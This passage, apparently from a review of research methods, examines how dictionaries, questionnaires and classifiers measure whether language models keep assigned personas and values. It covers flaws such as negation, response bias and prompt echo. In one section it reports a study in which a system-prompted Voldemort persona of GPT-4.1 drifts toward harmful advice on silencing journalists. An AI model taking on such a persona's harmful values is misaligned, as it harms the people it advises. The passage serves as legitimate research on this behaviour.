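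That sounds like proof that the personas took hold. But a classifier can reach such a figure by adding up many modest differences. If two equally large groups differ by d standard deviations in each of k independent categories, the difference along the best combination of categories is:

combined difference = d × √k

An accuracy of 98.5% requires a combined difference of about 4.3 standard deviations. If the 62 categories were independent, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations in each would be enough. LIWC's categories overlap, so the real differences were probably larger, at least in some categories. But one cannot tell from the accuracy alone which words differed or whether they had anything to do with personality.

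The word count also can't show which of the five traits the agents expressed, since the two personas differed in all of them. The two groups' neuroticism scores overlapped on a questionnaire the agents answered before writing, so by that measure the prompts had failed to separate them on this trait. The creative agents used fewer negative emotion words than the analytical ones. People higher in neuroticism tend to use more of these words, while people higher in agreeableness or conscientiousness tend to use fewer. When a prompt combines all three traits, the count can't show whether the neuroticism was missing or the other two outweighed it.

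Frisch and Giulianelli then had each agent write its story after reading one by an agent of the other type. The classifier's accuracy dropped to 66.15%. The creative agents' language moved further towards that of their partners than the analytical agents' did, and the creative agents used more words for sadness and negative emotion than before.

The creative agents' questionnaire answers remained stable after the exchange. The analytical agents' answers shifted towards the creative profile, but they had shifted even more after writing a story alone. Frisch and Giulianelli therefore call the analytical agents inconsistent and do not conclude that they were adapting to their partners. The creative persona was thus the less stable of the two by word counts but the more stable by questionnaire.

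The drop to 66.15% doesn't prove that the agents lost their personalities. An agent that has just read a sad story may write another because sadness is now the subject, even if its personality hasn't changed. The exchange was also only one turn long, with no reply, so it is a poor guide to what would happen over a long conversation.

### Questionnaires and status updates

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by changing one trait at a time. They described each of the Big Five at nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" and "silent" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Combining each of these 45 descriptions with 50 short biographies gave 2,250 prompts. For each prompt, the model answered a 300-item personality questionnaire and, separately, wrote social media status updates. Apply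 Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text, then rated the updates.

For four models, including Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o, the questionnaire scores correlated with the ratings of the text at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire accurately captures a personality that also shows in the model's behavior. Using graded levels is a better test than contrasting two extremes, because the ratings had to rise step by step with the prompt. They mostly did, with average correlations between prompted and rated levels of 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model.

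However, the comparison with people is misleading, because the models received the same adjectives for both the questionnaire and the text. People who fill in a questionnaire and later write a status update aren't told how anxious to be in either. If the level in the prompt correlates at 0.9 with the questionnaire and at 0.75 with the text, the two scores will correlate at about 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68, even if they have nothing in common except the prompt. A correlation of 0.67 is about what one would expect from a model that follows the same instruction twice.

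A developer who wants anxious-sounding text can get it, and the questionnaire is a fair indication of how anxious it will sound. But the result doesn't show that the model has a disposition that would carry over to other tasks. In *The Personality Illusion*, for instance, the agreeable persona hardly changed the models' sycophancy.

The most frequent words in the status updates also make the high correlation less surprising. When Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model, played an extremely neurotic person, its most frequent words included "hate", "depressed", "stressed", "nervous" and "sad". When it played an extremely emotionally stable person, they included "happy", "relaxing" and "wonderful". Any program that estimates personality from text should be able to tell these apart. The difference seems much subtler among real people, whose emotional stability has a correlation of −0.09 with their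 use of anxiety words.

### From separation to expression

Even if a program can tell two personas apart by their words, the model may not have expressed the two personalities, because texts can differ for many reasons. If a prompt told half of the agents to write about the seaside and the other half about an office, a classifier using LIWC counts would probably separate the two sets of texts very well, even though they differed in topic rather than personality.

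A difference in word counts between personas shows that the prompt changed the text. If the counts don't differ over many varied tasks, the persona prompt probably had no effect. Researchers need three more results to show that the change was the intended one. First, the words should differ in the direction that research on people predicts, as they did for GPT-3.5's neurotic personas with anxiety words but not with sadness words. Second, the prompt should change the intended trait more than the others, which researchers can test only by varying one trait at a time or, as in *PersonaLLM*, using every combination of traits. Third, readers who don't know the prompt should notice the trait.

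By these standards, the evidence is good for extraversion in GPT-4's stories. Of 18 links between extraversion and word use, 10 appeared in both the personas and people, and most readers recognized the trait without being told who had written the story. For neuroticism, the only supporting evidence comes from word counts. Readers may not need to recognize neuroticism in a simulated person, since it is hard to spot in real people too, but then the simulated person's word counts should be about as weakly related to neuroticism as real people's are.

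Even for extraversion, a word count over a whole story can miss a persona that changes halfway through. One reader in *PersonaLLM* complained that a story's writer began as a "social butterfly" and ended up wanting predictability and time alone. A LIWC count would have averaged the two halves, making the writer look moderately sociable.

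## Can a value dictionary show that a model keeps its stated values?

A value dictionary can show which values a model writes about, but not whether the model supports them, because people attack a value with much the same words they use to defend it. This is a problem when counts of value words are used to test whether a model keeps the values it was given.

In 2023, Fischer and colleagues applied the Personal Values Dictionary to ChatGPT's text and concluded that value content passed from their prompts into the replies with high fidelity. Their results support this conclusion only if "value content" means the subject of a text rather than the values of whoever wrote it.

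### Asking ChatGPT to elaborate

Fischer and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT, with the words "Elaborate on:" followed by a phrase from Schwartz's theory. Some phrases were items from a 57-item values questionnaire, such as "It is important to him/her to form his/her views independently." Others were short definitions of values, or only their names. The questionnaire divides Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones; for instance, it splits security into personal and societal security. The researchers sent each prompt five times and collected 285 replies to items, 95 to definitions and 95 to names.

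They then counted the dictionary words in the replies. Replies to the items about personal security contained 205 security words and 419 words for the other nine values, of which universalism had the most, with 111. This was a "hit", because the matching value had the highest count. Two further scores show how far the matching words dominated:

concept validity = matching words / all dictionary words = 205 / 624 = 0.33

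signal-to-noise ratio = matching words / other dictionary words = 205 / 419 = 0.49

Every value was a hit when the prompts were questionnaire items. There was one miss when the prompts were definitions. Replies about benevolence (caring for people close to oneself) contained 62 universalism words and only 24 benevolence words. There were three misses when the prompts were the names of the values.

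Concept validity averaged about 0.42 in all three conditions, far above the chance baseline of 0.10 that Fischer and colleagues use, which assumes words are spread evenly over ten values. That baseline is a little too simple, because the lists differ in length and some contain more common words, but recalculating it from the item counts in their supplement raises it only to about 0.11.

The mean signal-to-noise ratios were 0.75 for items and definitions and 0.78 for names, so a typical set of replies had about three matching words for every four that belonged to other values. The signal-to-noise ratio always equals v / (1 − v), where v is concept validity, so it adds no evidence beyond concept validity.

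A third score, discriminant validity, is calculated by word list rather than by prompt. For the security list, it is the share of all security words that came from replies about security. The average was 0.43 for items, 0.42 for definitions and 0.45 for names.

These figures are hard to compare between values, because some values had more prompts than others. With names, achievement scored 0.31 and universalism 0.33, but achievement covers only one of the 17 narrow values in the tables, while universalism covers three. If words had fallen evenly across the replies, achievement would have scored about 0.06 and universalism about 0.18. Achievement words were therefore a much better sign than universalism words that a reply was about their value.

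### How much was repetition?

When the prompts were value names, "security" and "power" were among the most common dictionary words in the replies. Security and power also had the two highest discriminant validity scores, 0.74 and 0.64 respectively. A model that elaborates on "security" can hardly avoid using the word, and the dictionary counts each use.

Repetition of the prompt's words probably explains why names did slightly better than items overall. Security scored 0.59 with items and power 0.45, and both rose sharply when their names became the prompt. The other eight values averaged 0.41 with items and 0.39 with names, so names had no advantage without those two. Deleting the prompt's own words and counting again would settle the matter, but Fischer and colleagues do not report doing this. Readers cannot easily do it themselves, because the supplement's table of counts for names repeats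 the one for items, apparently by mistake.

Repeating words from a definition can also lower a score. The study defines personal security as safety in one's immediate environment, but the dictionary lists "environment" under universalism. The word was one of the most common in the replies to definitions, and the replies about personal security contained almost as many universalism words (89) as security words (98).

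However, repetition can't explain everything. All the achievement items together contained only one word from the achievement list, yet the replies to them contained 179 achievement words, compared with 103 self-direction words. ChatGPT must have responded to the subject of the items with words of its own. This is the best evidence that the subject carried through to the replies.

The dictionary itself did less well on the items. Nine of the 14 dictionary words in the security items were security words. The others included "protect", which counts towards universalism, and "avoid", which counts towards conformity. Three of the five dictionary words in the tradition items matched their value, as did 11 of the 17 in the universalism items. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary did not identify the values of individual items well.

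Psychologists wrote each of these items to express one particular value, so they should be easy cases. The results for ChatGPT look better because each count pools several replies, so stray matches matter less.

Pooling doesn't remove recurring errors, such as those caused by words like "society" and "social". The dictionary assigns both to universalism, but they are hard to avoid when writing about rules, safety or customs, and they were among the most common words in the replies. Fischer and colleagues also used the counts to map the ten values, placing values close together if their words tended to occur in the same replies, and compared the map with Schwartz's circle. One dimension of the map matched the theory fairly well, with similarity scores between 0.83 and 0.92. The other scored only 0.41 to 0.53, well below the 0.85 that psychologists usually require. Universalism appeared near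 conformity and security, contrary to the theory.

The same words make it harder to tell whether ChatGPT leans towards particular values, which was the study's main question. Universalism words were the most frequent in all three conditions, and Fischer and colleagues see this as possible evidence of a slight liberal bias. But half of the universalism words in the replies to items came from replies about universalism, which had more prompts than any other value. Leaving out each value's own replies puts self-direction first, with about 61 words per prompted value, followed by universalism with 50, while tradition has only seven. This ranking still looks liberal, but it may reflect little more than ChatGPT's frequent use of "individual" and "society".

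### Naming a value and endorsing it

Suppose two models write about security. One writes, "Security comes first, because nobody enjoys freedom in constant danger." The other writes, "Security is the excuse governments give when they exaggerate a danger to take away our freedom." Both sentences contain "security" and "danger", which the dictionary lists as security words, so both score two even though only the first model supports the value.

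Elaborating on a value doesn't require supporting it anyway. A model that explained the appeal of power and then condemned it would have done what the prompt asked. Nobody had told ChatGPT to hold any of these values, so it had none to keep or abandon. Fischer and colleagues suggest that companies could use ChatGPT to draft statements of their values. Staying on the subject is useful for that purpose, but it is not the same as holding to a set of values.

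*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for a related task, which tell models to pick the Schwartz value that a short text expresses, regardless of their own preferences. A model could do this perfectly without holding any of the values it recognized.

Even people's choice of value words reveals little about their values. Before turning to ChatGPT, Fischer and several colleagues tried a value dictionary on human writing. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* reports average correlations with the writers' questionnaire answers of 0.07 and 0.12 for stories about their own lives, and 0.01 for stories about ambiguous stimuli. Here too, the dictionary seems to have measured what the stories were about more than the writers' values. The autobiographical stories emphasized achievement more than the questionnaires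 did, probably because memorable episodes often involve success.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) offer a way to see how much the distinction matters for models. They tested 35 configurations of openly available models (each a model with fixed settings) on 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over how to deploy AI. In one task, the models wrote briefly what should be done and why. An automatic scorer then looked for each of Schwartz's values in the answer and estimated whether the answer supported or opposed it.

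The scorer found self-direction in 28% of answers, more than any other value, but the average direction for that value was only +0.30 on a scale from −1 (opposition) to +1 (support). It found universalism in 4.5% of answers, nearly always with support (+0.96). It found power in 7%, with an average of −0.03, so opposition and support nearly cancelled out.

A measure that only detects values would therefore rank self-direction first. When the measure also distinguishes support for a value from opposition to it, self-direction drops to fifth, behind benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. The error would be worst for power. If a developer instructed a model to distrust power and the model criticized power in every answer, a dictionary would make it appear to value power highly.

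### Do a model's values agree across tasks?

Even a scorer that reliably recognized support for a value would measure a model's values only in the task being scored. A model states its values most directly in a questionnaire. If it keeps them, it should show roughly the same priorities when it makes choices and gives advice.

To test this, Chetvergov and colleagues also had the models complete a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The models rated ready-made responses to the 5,144 situations one at a time, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and chose between pairs of them. Each pair appeared in both orders because many models favor either the first or the second option. This table ranks some of the values by their average score in each task, where 1 is the highest.

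| Value | Questionnaire | Rating responses | Choosing between responses | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranked next to last in the models' questionnaire answers but near the top in the other three tasks. Universalism ranked higher in the questionnaire than in the other tasks. For individual models, the median rank correlation with written answers was 0.037 for the questionnaire, 0.43 for ratings and 0.50 for choices. The median correlation between ratings and choices was 0.73.

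The last figure is probably too high, because the models judged the same ready-made responses in both tasks, so the same value scores went into both profiles. The near-zero figure may be too low. The questionnaire has no items in common with the situations, and it covers only 14 configurations because the others didn't give enough usable answers. The situations also call for some values more than others. Security ranked highest in the written answers to AI dilemmas, and conformity ranked highest in the answers to everyday ones. A model that ranks universalism above security would not contradict itself by recommending caution with a dangerous machine.

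The results also depend on how the answers are scored. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the written answers. Their main method found no value in almost half of the answers, while the other four found at least one in more than 96%. The main method and a classifier that scores each sentence agreed on the leading value in only 31% of answers. When three people labelled the values in each of 200 answers, they too reached only moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa = 0.415).

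The main method left so many answers without a value that no configuration met the study's requirement for claiming that two tasks showed the same values. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat these correlations as exploratory. They claim only that the evidence doesn't establish a single set of values across tasks, not that the models lack stable values.

The firmest results do not depend on a scorer. When two responses had different ratings, the models tended to choose the one they had rated higher. They did so at a median rate of about 73%, with ties counted as half, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 17 configurations with enough data, ten met all the statistical requirements. Ratings are therefore somewhat related to choices, but hardly enough to predict any single one. For one situation, for instance, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building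 a support network. It then preferred a different response in every comparison, and it recommended a divorce lawyer when it wrote its own answer.

The models chose their own words much more consistently when Chetvergov and colleagues later had them pick between the answer they had written and the ready-made responses. A comparison scored 1 if the model consistently chose its own answer, −1 if it consistently chose the alternative, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was 0.79, and all 17 configurations with sufficient data favored their own answers.

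This kind of consistency may not have anything to do with values. A model might prefer its own answer because the answer is more detailed, gives reasons or is in a familiar style. To test whether values explain the preference, researchers would have to offer alternatives of similar length and style that favor a different value.

### Questionnaires that reveal what they measure

Questionnaires might give different results from other tasks partly because their purpose is obvious. An item about having a forgiving nature plainly concerns agreeableness, so a model can recognize the trait and give the answer its training made seem desirable, whether or not it would be forgiving in a conversation.

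Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, tested this explanation on eight open models. They compared questionnaire answers with the probability that each model would produce certain replies to real queries from users and advice columns. The replies came from a dataset in which 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also filled in questionnaires. A reply counted towards a value if the ratings correlated with people's scores on that value beyond 0.3 in either direction. For each value, Song and colleagues then calculated:

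score = average of log P(reply | query) over all replies linked to the value

A model's values ranked similarly on two value questionnaires, both developed by Schwartz, with an average correlation of 0.74. The questionnaires' correlations with the probability scores were only 0.31 and 0.28. Models could also identify which value or trait a questionnaire item measured (average F1 between 0.69 and 0.83), but could hardly do so for the replies (0.09).

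As printed, the formula for the probability score doesn't adjust for length, although a longer reply usually has a lower probability whatever values it expresses. The formula also has no minus sign for replies with negative correlations, so a reply that people who value power reject could raise the score for power. Either problem could make a model's stable values look inconsistent.

Song and colleagues checked whether the replies contain usable information about values. When they used people's ratings instead of the models' probabilities, the value linked to a reply explained 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. With the probabilities, it explained no more than expected by chance. The replies therefore carry some information about values, but length and wording might obscure it in the probabilities.

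Song and colleagues ran a more direct test by rewriting the questionnaire items so that their purpose was less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". If the models had been responding to obvious cues, their answers to items on the same trait should have agreed less after the rewrite. Answers about personality did agree less, and the share of their variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models.

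For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But the rewriting hardly disguised the values, since the models' F1 at recognizing them fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The explanation is therefore well supported for personality questionnaires and plausible for value questionnaires.

Personas widened the gap between the two measures. Song and colleagues told seven of the models to take on personas, such as a person over 80 or someone with right-wing views. They compared the resulting change in values with how that group differs from others in the European Social Survey, using a score of 1 for a change in the same direction and −1 for the opposite. The average score was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. For the right-wing persona, the scores were 0.70 and −0.69.

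A researcher who relied on the questionnaire would conclude that the model had adopted a conservative's values, even though the replies it had become more likely to give suggested the opposite. However, these replies were fixed, and a model playing an 80-year-old might express the right values in different words. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture freely written text. Their result is also compatible with Serapio-García and colleagues' finding that questionnaires closely matched status updates, because the prompts in that study listed the trait adjectives.

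Some results are more favorable to consistency. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) measures whether a model takes the same position when a question is paraphrased, translated, replaced by a similar one or changed from multiple choice to an open question. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite it as finding relative consistency between multiple-choice and open questions. The contrast with *STONIC* may be smaller than it seems. Supporting or opposing something specific is much narrower than ranking ten abstract values, so a model could take steady positions on specific questions even if its ranking depended on the situation.

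Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on scenarios that offer two legitimate choices, each favoring one end of a scale of cultural values. Changing the role, topic, language or randomness setting could shift a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed much the same. A developer therefore has more reason to trust a comparison of two models on the same kind of task than to expect either model's score to hold on a different kind.

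## How do synonyms, negation and repeated prompt words distort the scores?

Suppose a developer gives a financial chatbot the persona "cautious, puts safety first", and a user asks whether to invest all their savings in one start-up. To test whether the chatbot keeps this persona, the developer counts how often "cautious" and "safety" appear in its reply. The chatbot might give any of these four replies.

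| | Reply | Matches | Keeps the persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I'd be cautious. For your own safety, keep most of the money out of it." | 2 | Yes |
| B | "Set six months' pay aside, and stake only what you could bear to lose." | 0 | Yes |
| C | "You need not be cautious, and safety is no reason to wait." | 2 | No |
| D | "As a cautious adviser who puts safety first, I say put it all in." | 2 | No |

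If the developer treats any match as a sign of consistency, the count classifies only reply A correctly. It accepts A, C and D, but only A keeps the persona, so its precision (the share of accepted replies that are consistent) is 1/3. It accepts one of the two consistent replies, so its recall is 1/2. Replies B, C and D each illustrate a different error, so these figures don't measure how often word counts fail in practice.

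### Missing words and stray words

A longer word list misses fewer consistent replies but accepts more inconsistent ones. Adding "careful" and "prudent" would catch many cautious replies, but not reply B, which contains no synonym for "cautious". To catch reply B, the developer would have to add words such as "aside" and "lose", and "lose" also occurs in incautious replies such as "You've nothing to lose."

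Experts who draw up long lists don't agree on the words either. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, compared three versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The original and version 2.0 share 281 words, less than half of the original and 13.8% of version 2.0. In the extended version, 89.5% of the words appear in neither of the others. Some of this difference is natural, because the words in the extended version came from ordinary readers. Even so, the same text could get a different moral profile from each dictionary. There are also gaps that no theory would justify, such as version 2.0 including "deify" but not "deified".

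Word counts can also pick up a value from a stray match. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 140-word Reddit post that a dictionary links to authority only because it contains the word "refuse" once. Other matches reflect the list-makers' assumptions. Version 2.0 assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so a persona that talks about its mother will score higher on care than one that talks about its father.

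Longer texts contain more matches of both kinds. Across the posts that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the number of matches correlated with the number of words at 0.59 for the original dictionary, 0.72 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the extended version. Dividing by length removed these strong correlations. But it doesn't help a researcher who counts a category as present whenever there is at least one match. If each word has a probability p of matching by accident, independently of the others, the probability of at least one accidental match in n words is:

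1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the probability is 18% for a 20-word reply and 76% for a 140-word reply. A model that writes long replies would therefore seem to express nearly every value on the list. Requiring several matches, or a minimum rate, reduces these errors but misses more replies like B. In comparisons with human coding, dictionaries often flag many texts in which the coders did not find the category.

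### Negated words

Reply C uses the persona's words to argue against the persona, as critics of a value often do.

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, found signs of this in a test set of 542 conversations. Each had a persona and 31 candidate replies, ten of which contradicted the persona. When three dialogue models of the time ranked the candidates by probability, all three put a contradictory reply first much more often than the reply from the original conversation.

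These top-ranked contradictions overlapped slightly more with the persona than suitable replies did. They scored 15.9 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The original replies scored 14.6, and the highest-ranked replies that agreed with the persona scored 14.5. The difference is small and concerns only the contradictions that the models ranked first, which may be the ones closest to the persona's wording. But a measure can't separate contradictions from suitable replies if it doesn't score the contradictions lower. SPICE, a measure designed to compare meaning, did give the contradictions the lowest score, 6.6, but the replies that agreed with the persona scored only slightly higher, at 7.1.

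A reply can contradict a persona by changing only one word. One persona in the test set includes the sentence "I am a blonde girl with short hair", and the original reply is "I have really short hair and it is blonde." The reply "I am a brunette girl with short hair" would contradict the persona, but each reply shares three of its four content words with the persona sentence (counting "really" as a content word), so both have a Persona-F1 of 0.75.

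The usual remedy for explicit negation is a rule that skips words after "not", "no" or "never", or reverses their scores. Such a rule can easily fail, as Reply C shows. If it skips only the next word after "not", it skips "be" and still counts "cautious". If it skips everything up to the comma, it leaves out "cautious" but still counts "safety", which comes before "no". Either way, the developer would accept the reply. The same rule would reject "Never gamble with your safety", because it would skip the only match.

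Negation rules have also made little difference. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues tried one on essays about values, it slightly weakened the correlation with the writers' questionnaire answers. Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with "Glass-box" Machine Learning*, compared negation with other weaknesses of dictionaries. Trained coders rated 4,800 online comments for integrative complexity, which is roughly how far a comment considers several viewpoints and connects them. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from an existing formula that adds seven LIWC categories and subtracts three.

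The formula assumes that word order and grammar don't matter, that a dictionary works equally well on any kind of text, and that one can add up categories with fixed weights. Dobbrick and colleagues tried to correct for one assumption at a time. This table shows how some of the versions correlated with the human ratings.

| Version | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | −0.07 | 0.01 |
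| Ignoring words after a negation | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Adding words typical of simple or complex comments | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| New weights for the ten categories | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Random forest using the ten categories | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Random forest using the full text | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees. It can let the effect of words like "but" depend on how many words like "because" the comment contains, rather than just adding the categories up. It did almost as well with only the ten category scores as with the full text. Dobbrick and colleagues conclude that the third assumption is the most harmful.

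That is probably right for complexity, although the comparison isn't quite fair to the other corrections. The new weights and the random forest were both based on human ratings of the same kind of comments, so they also adapted the formula to a new type of text. A negation rule was not based on such ratings, and it was unlikely to fix a formula whose scores were unrelated to them in the first place.

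Complexity is also a poor test case for negation. Adding "not" to a comment can leave its complexity unchanged, but it can also turn cautious advice into reckless advice. For personas and values, the study is therefore stronger evidence against equal weights than for the claim that negation hardly matters. Better weights wouldn't correct reply C's score, because it contains the same two counted words as reply A.

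### Models that give the same answer to opposite questions

In reply C, the model's position is clear but the count scores it wrongly. In other cases, the scorer classifies every answer correctly but the model's answers contradict each other. For example, the cautious chatbot might say no both to "Should I put all my savings into this start-up?" and to "Should I keep my savings out of this start-up?" A better scorer would not fix this, and a researcher who asks only the first question won't notice it.

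Reversed statements were a serious problem for early chatbots. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on 693 questionnaire statements and reversed versions of them. Of the 15 models measured for consistency, ten did about as well as random answers or worse. All 15 were less consistent when the reversed statement avoided negation words than when it added a word such as "not". Giving models a persona generally made them less consistent, although an extraverted persona improved consistency on questions about extraversion. The models tested, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now long out of date.

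The problem persists in newer models. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on 14 moral dilemmas. The models had to agree or disagree with statements that people "should" or "should not" take an action. Agreeing with "should" or disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the action. Four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the statement used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not".

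The small models disagreed with "should" statements 76% of the time and with "should not" statements 77% of the time. They may have failed to change their answer when the statement was negated, rather than changed their minds. Commercial models were mostly more stable, but agreement between models still fell from 73% to 59% when the statement was negated.

Part of the swing comes from how the responses were counted, although human coding of a sample confirmed that the instability was real. The counting method overstated endorsement by 38% in that sample, because a model that rejects a ban on an action does not necessarily recommend that action. In 13% of the sample, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision, a conflict that recording only "agree" or "disagree" would have missed.

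The small models may be responding to the action and ignoring the "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) suggests this explanation and reports similar figures for the same kinds of statements. Alternatively, the models may favour one response whatever the statement says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that somewhat older models leaned towards answering "no" in English, whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

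The best evidence for the second explanation comes from questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some items describe a trait and others describe its opposite. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. The average ratings of the two kinds of item give separate estimates of the trait and of response bias, the tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the question:

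trait = midpoint + (forward average − reversed average) / 2

response bias = (forward average + reversed average) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model rates both of these items 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, the midpoint, and its response bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. A questionnaire with only the forward item would have given it a score of 4 and made it look anxious.

Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Some models tended to give high ratings and others low ones. Leaving out the reversed items that contained negation words changed the correlation between reversed and non-reversed items by at most 0.08, so negation words were not the cause. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but did not disappear.

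A researcher testing whether a persona changed a model's answers should therefore include reversed questions, even if none of them contains "not". But Meyer and colleagues tested models in their default state, so their results don't show how far a persona prompt can overcome the bias.

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) reports more encouraging results for personas. Simulated people responded to 342 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "kind" and "unkind", and got a score near 1 for a pair if they accepted one adjective and rejected the other. The score was at least 0.75 for 83% of the pairs. Some of the lowest scores may not reflect contradictions. The pair "ladylike" and "unladylike" scored 0.289 because the simulated people rejected words tied to gender, and a man could reasonably say that neither word describes him.

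### Repeating the prompt

Reply D shows the error that is hardest to correct, prompt echo, in which a reply reuses the prompt's own words. It repeats the persona description almost word for word and then does not follow it.

The difficulty is that the assigned persona affects the score in two ways. It may change the advice, which is what the developer wants to measure, and it also puts new words in front of the model that it can copy. The difference in scores between two personas therefore has two parts:

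difference in score = effect of different advice + effect of copied words

Suppose the chatbot recommends putting everything into the start-up whatever its persona, but always begins by restating that persona. Every reply has two matches when the persona is "cautious, puts safety first" and none when it is "bold, loves a gamble". The score correlates perfectly with the assigned persona, although the advice never changes. Collecting more replies wouldn't help, because each would contain the same error.

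Missed synonyms usually make two personas look more alike than they are, so a researcher who overlooks them is likely to underestimate a persona's effect. Repeated prompt words make the personas look more different, which is usually the result the researcher hopes for. This repetition also shifts scores in the same direction for every value or trait, as when ChatGPT repeated the names of the values that Fischer and colleagues had asked it to elaborate on.

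Telling a model not to repeat its persona doesn't reliably stop it from doing so. In *PersonaLLM*, GPT-3.5 used trait words in almost all its stories despite being told not to mention its traits. A model can also repeat words from its prompt and still keep its persona. Reply A, for example, repeats both counted words and gives cautious advice.

*Personascope* (2026), by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, gives an unusually clear example of the gap between claiming a persona and acting on it. They had GPT-4.1 play Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, using four methods: biographical examples in the prompt, further training tied to special tags, ordinary further training, and a two-sentence system prompt (a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation).

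All four versions of the model said they were Voldemort when asked who they were. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with biographical examples refused to help, while the version with the system prompt recommended turning the public against the journalists. Counting the word "Voldemort" in the introductions would not have shown this difference.

Berczi and colleagues scored each version on two scales from 0 to 1. Persona adoption measures how firmly the model claims to be the character, including when someone asks it to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far the persona shifts its answers towards harmful or misaligned ones.

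| How the persona was induced | Persona adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Training tied to tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary further training | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The versions' introductions were nearly identical, but their persona-adoption scores differed under pressure. The two versions with the lowest value drift also differed in adoption, so a firmer claim to be Voldemort did not always come with more of his values.

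The gap is even clearer with a second persona, Thor, a self-described AI that other researchers had found in a model trained to misbehave. The model named itself Thor in all eight samples but refused all 40 requests for harmful help, even though its system prompt had waived ethical constraints.

These results have some limits as evidence about echo. The trained versions had already learned the name, so when they introduced themselves they were not strictly repeating the prompt. The value-drift scale also measures mainly harm. When the model played Marie Curie, a harmless character, it adopted the persona deeply and, as expected, showed almost no drift. Finally, the scores come from a model judge, GPT-4.1. When Berczi and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 regrade the four Voldemort versions, the order of the methods stayed the same and the largest change was from 0.64 to 0.58.

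The user's question can also supply words and ideas for the model to copy. Berczi and colleagues found that several early results fell sharply when they replaced leading questions with open ones. The rate of one behaviour in a model trained to act as Voldemort fell from 80% to 0%, and the rate of another fell from 94% to 55%. If a researcher controls for the persona prompt but then asks, "As a cautious adviser, what would you say?", the question reintroduces one of the counted words.

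### Controls for prompt echo

The simplest control is to delete the prompt's words from the count. The developer would use a longer list of words for caution and remove "cautious", "safety" and related forms such as "caution" and "safe". Reply D would then correctly score 0, but so would reply A, which gives cautious advice using the same two words. The deletion can also distort comparisons between personas, because a persona described with ten words from the list has more words removed from its count than one described with two. And a model can still echo the idea in other words, for example with "As a prudent adviser, I say put it all in."

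The developer can also score the prompt alone. The description "cautious, puts safety first" contains two matches, so a reply with two matches has no more than the prompt. If prompt scores predict reply scores almost perfectly across many prompts, the developer has reason to suspect that the model is echoing the prompts. This check can't confirm the suspicion, because a model that followed its personas would also tend to use more words for caution when the prompt contained more of them.

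For a swapped-persona baseline, the developer gives the model a different persona, such as a bold one, asks the same question, and counts "cautious" and "safety" again. Like the comparison with no persona in *AUTOPAL*, this baseline removes matches that the topic alone would produce. But it doesn't remove echo. The bold persona gives the model "bold" and "gamble" to copy instead of "cautious" and "safety", so copying still creates a difference between the two sets of replies.

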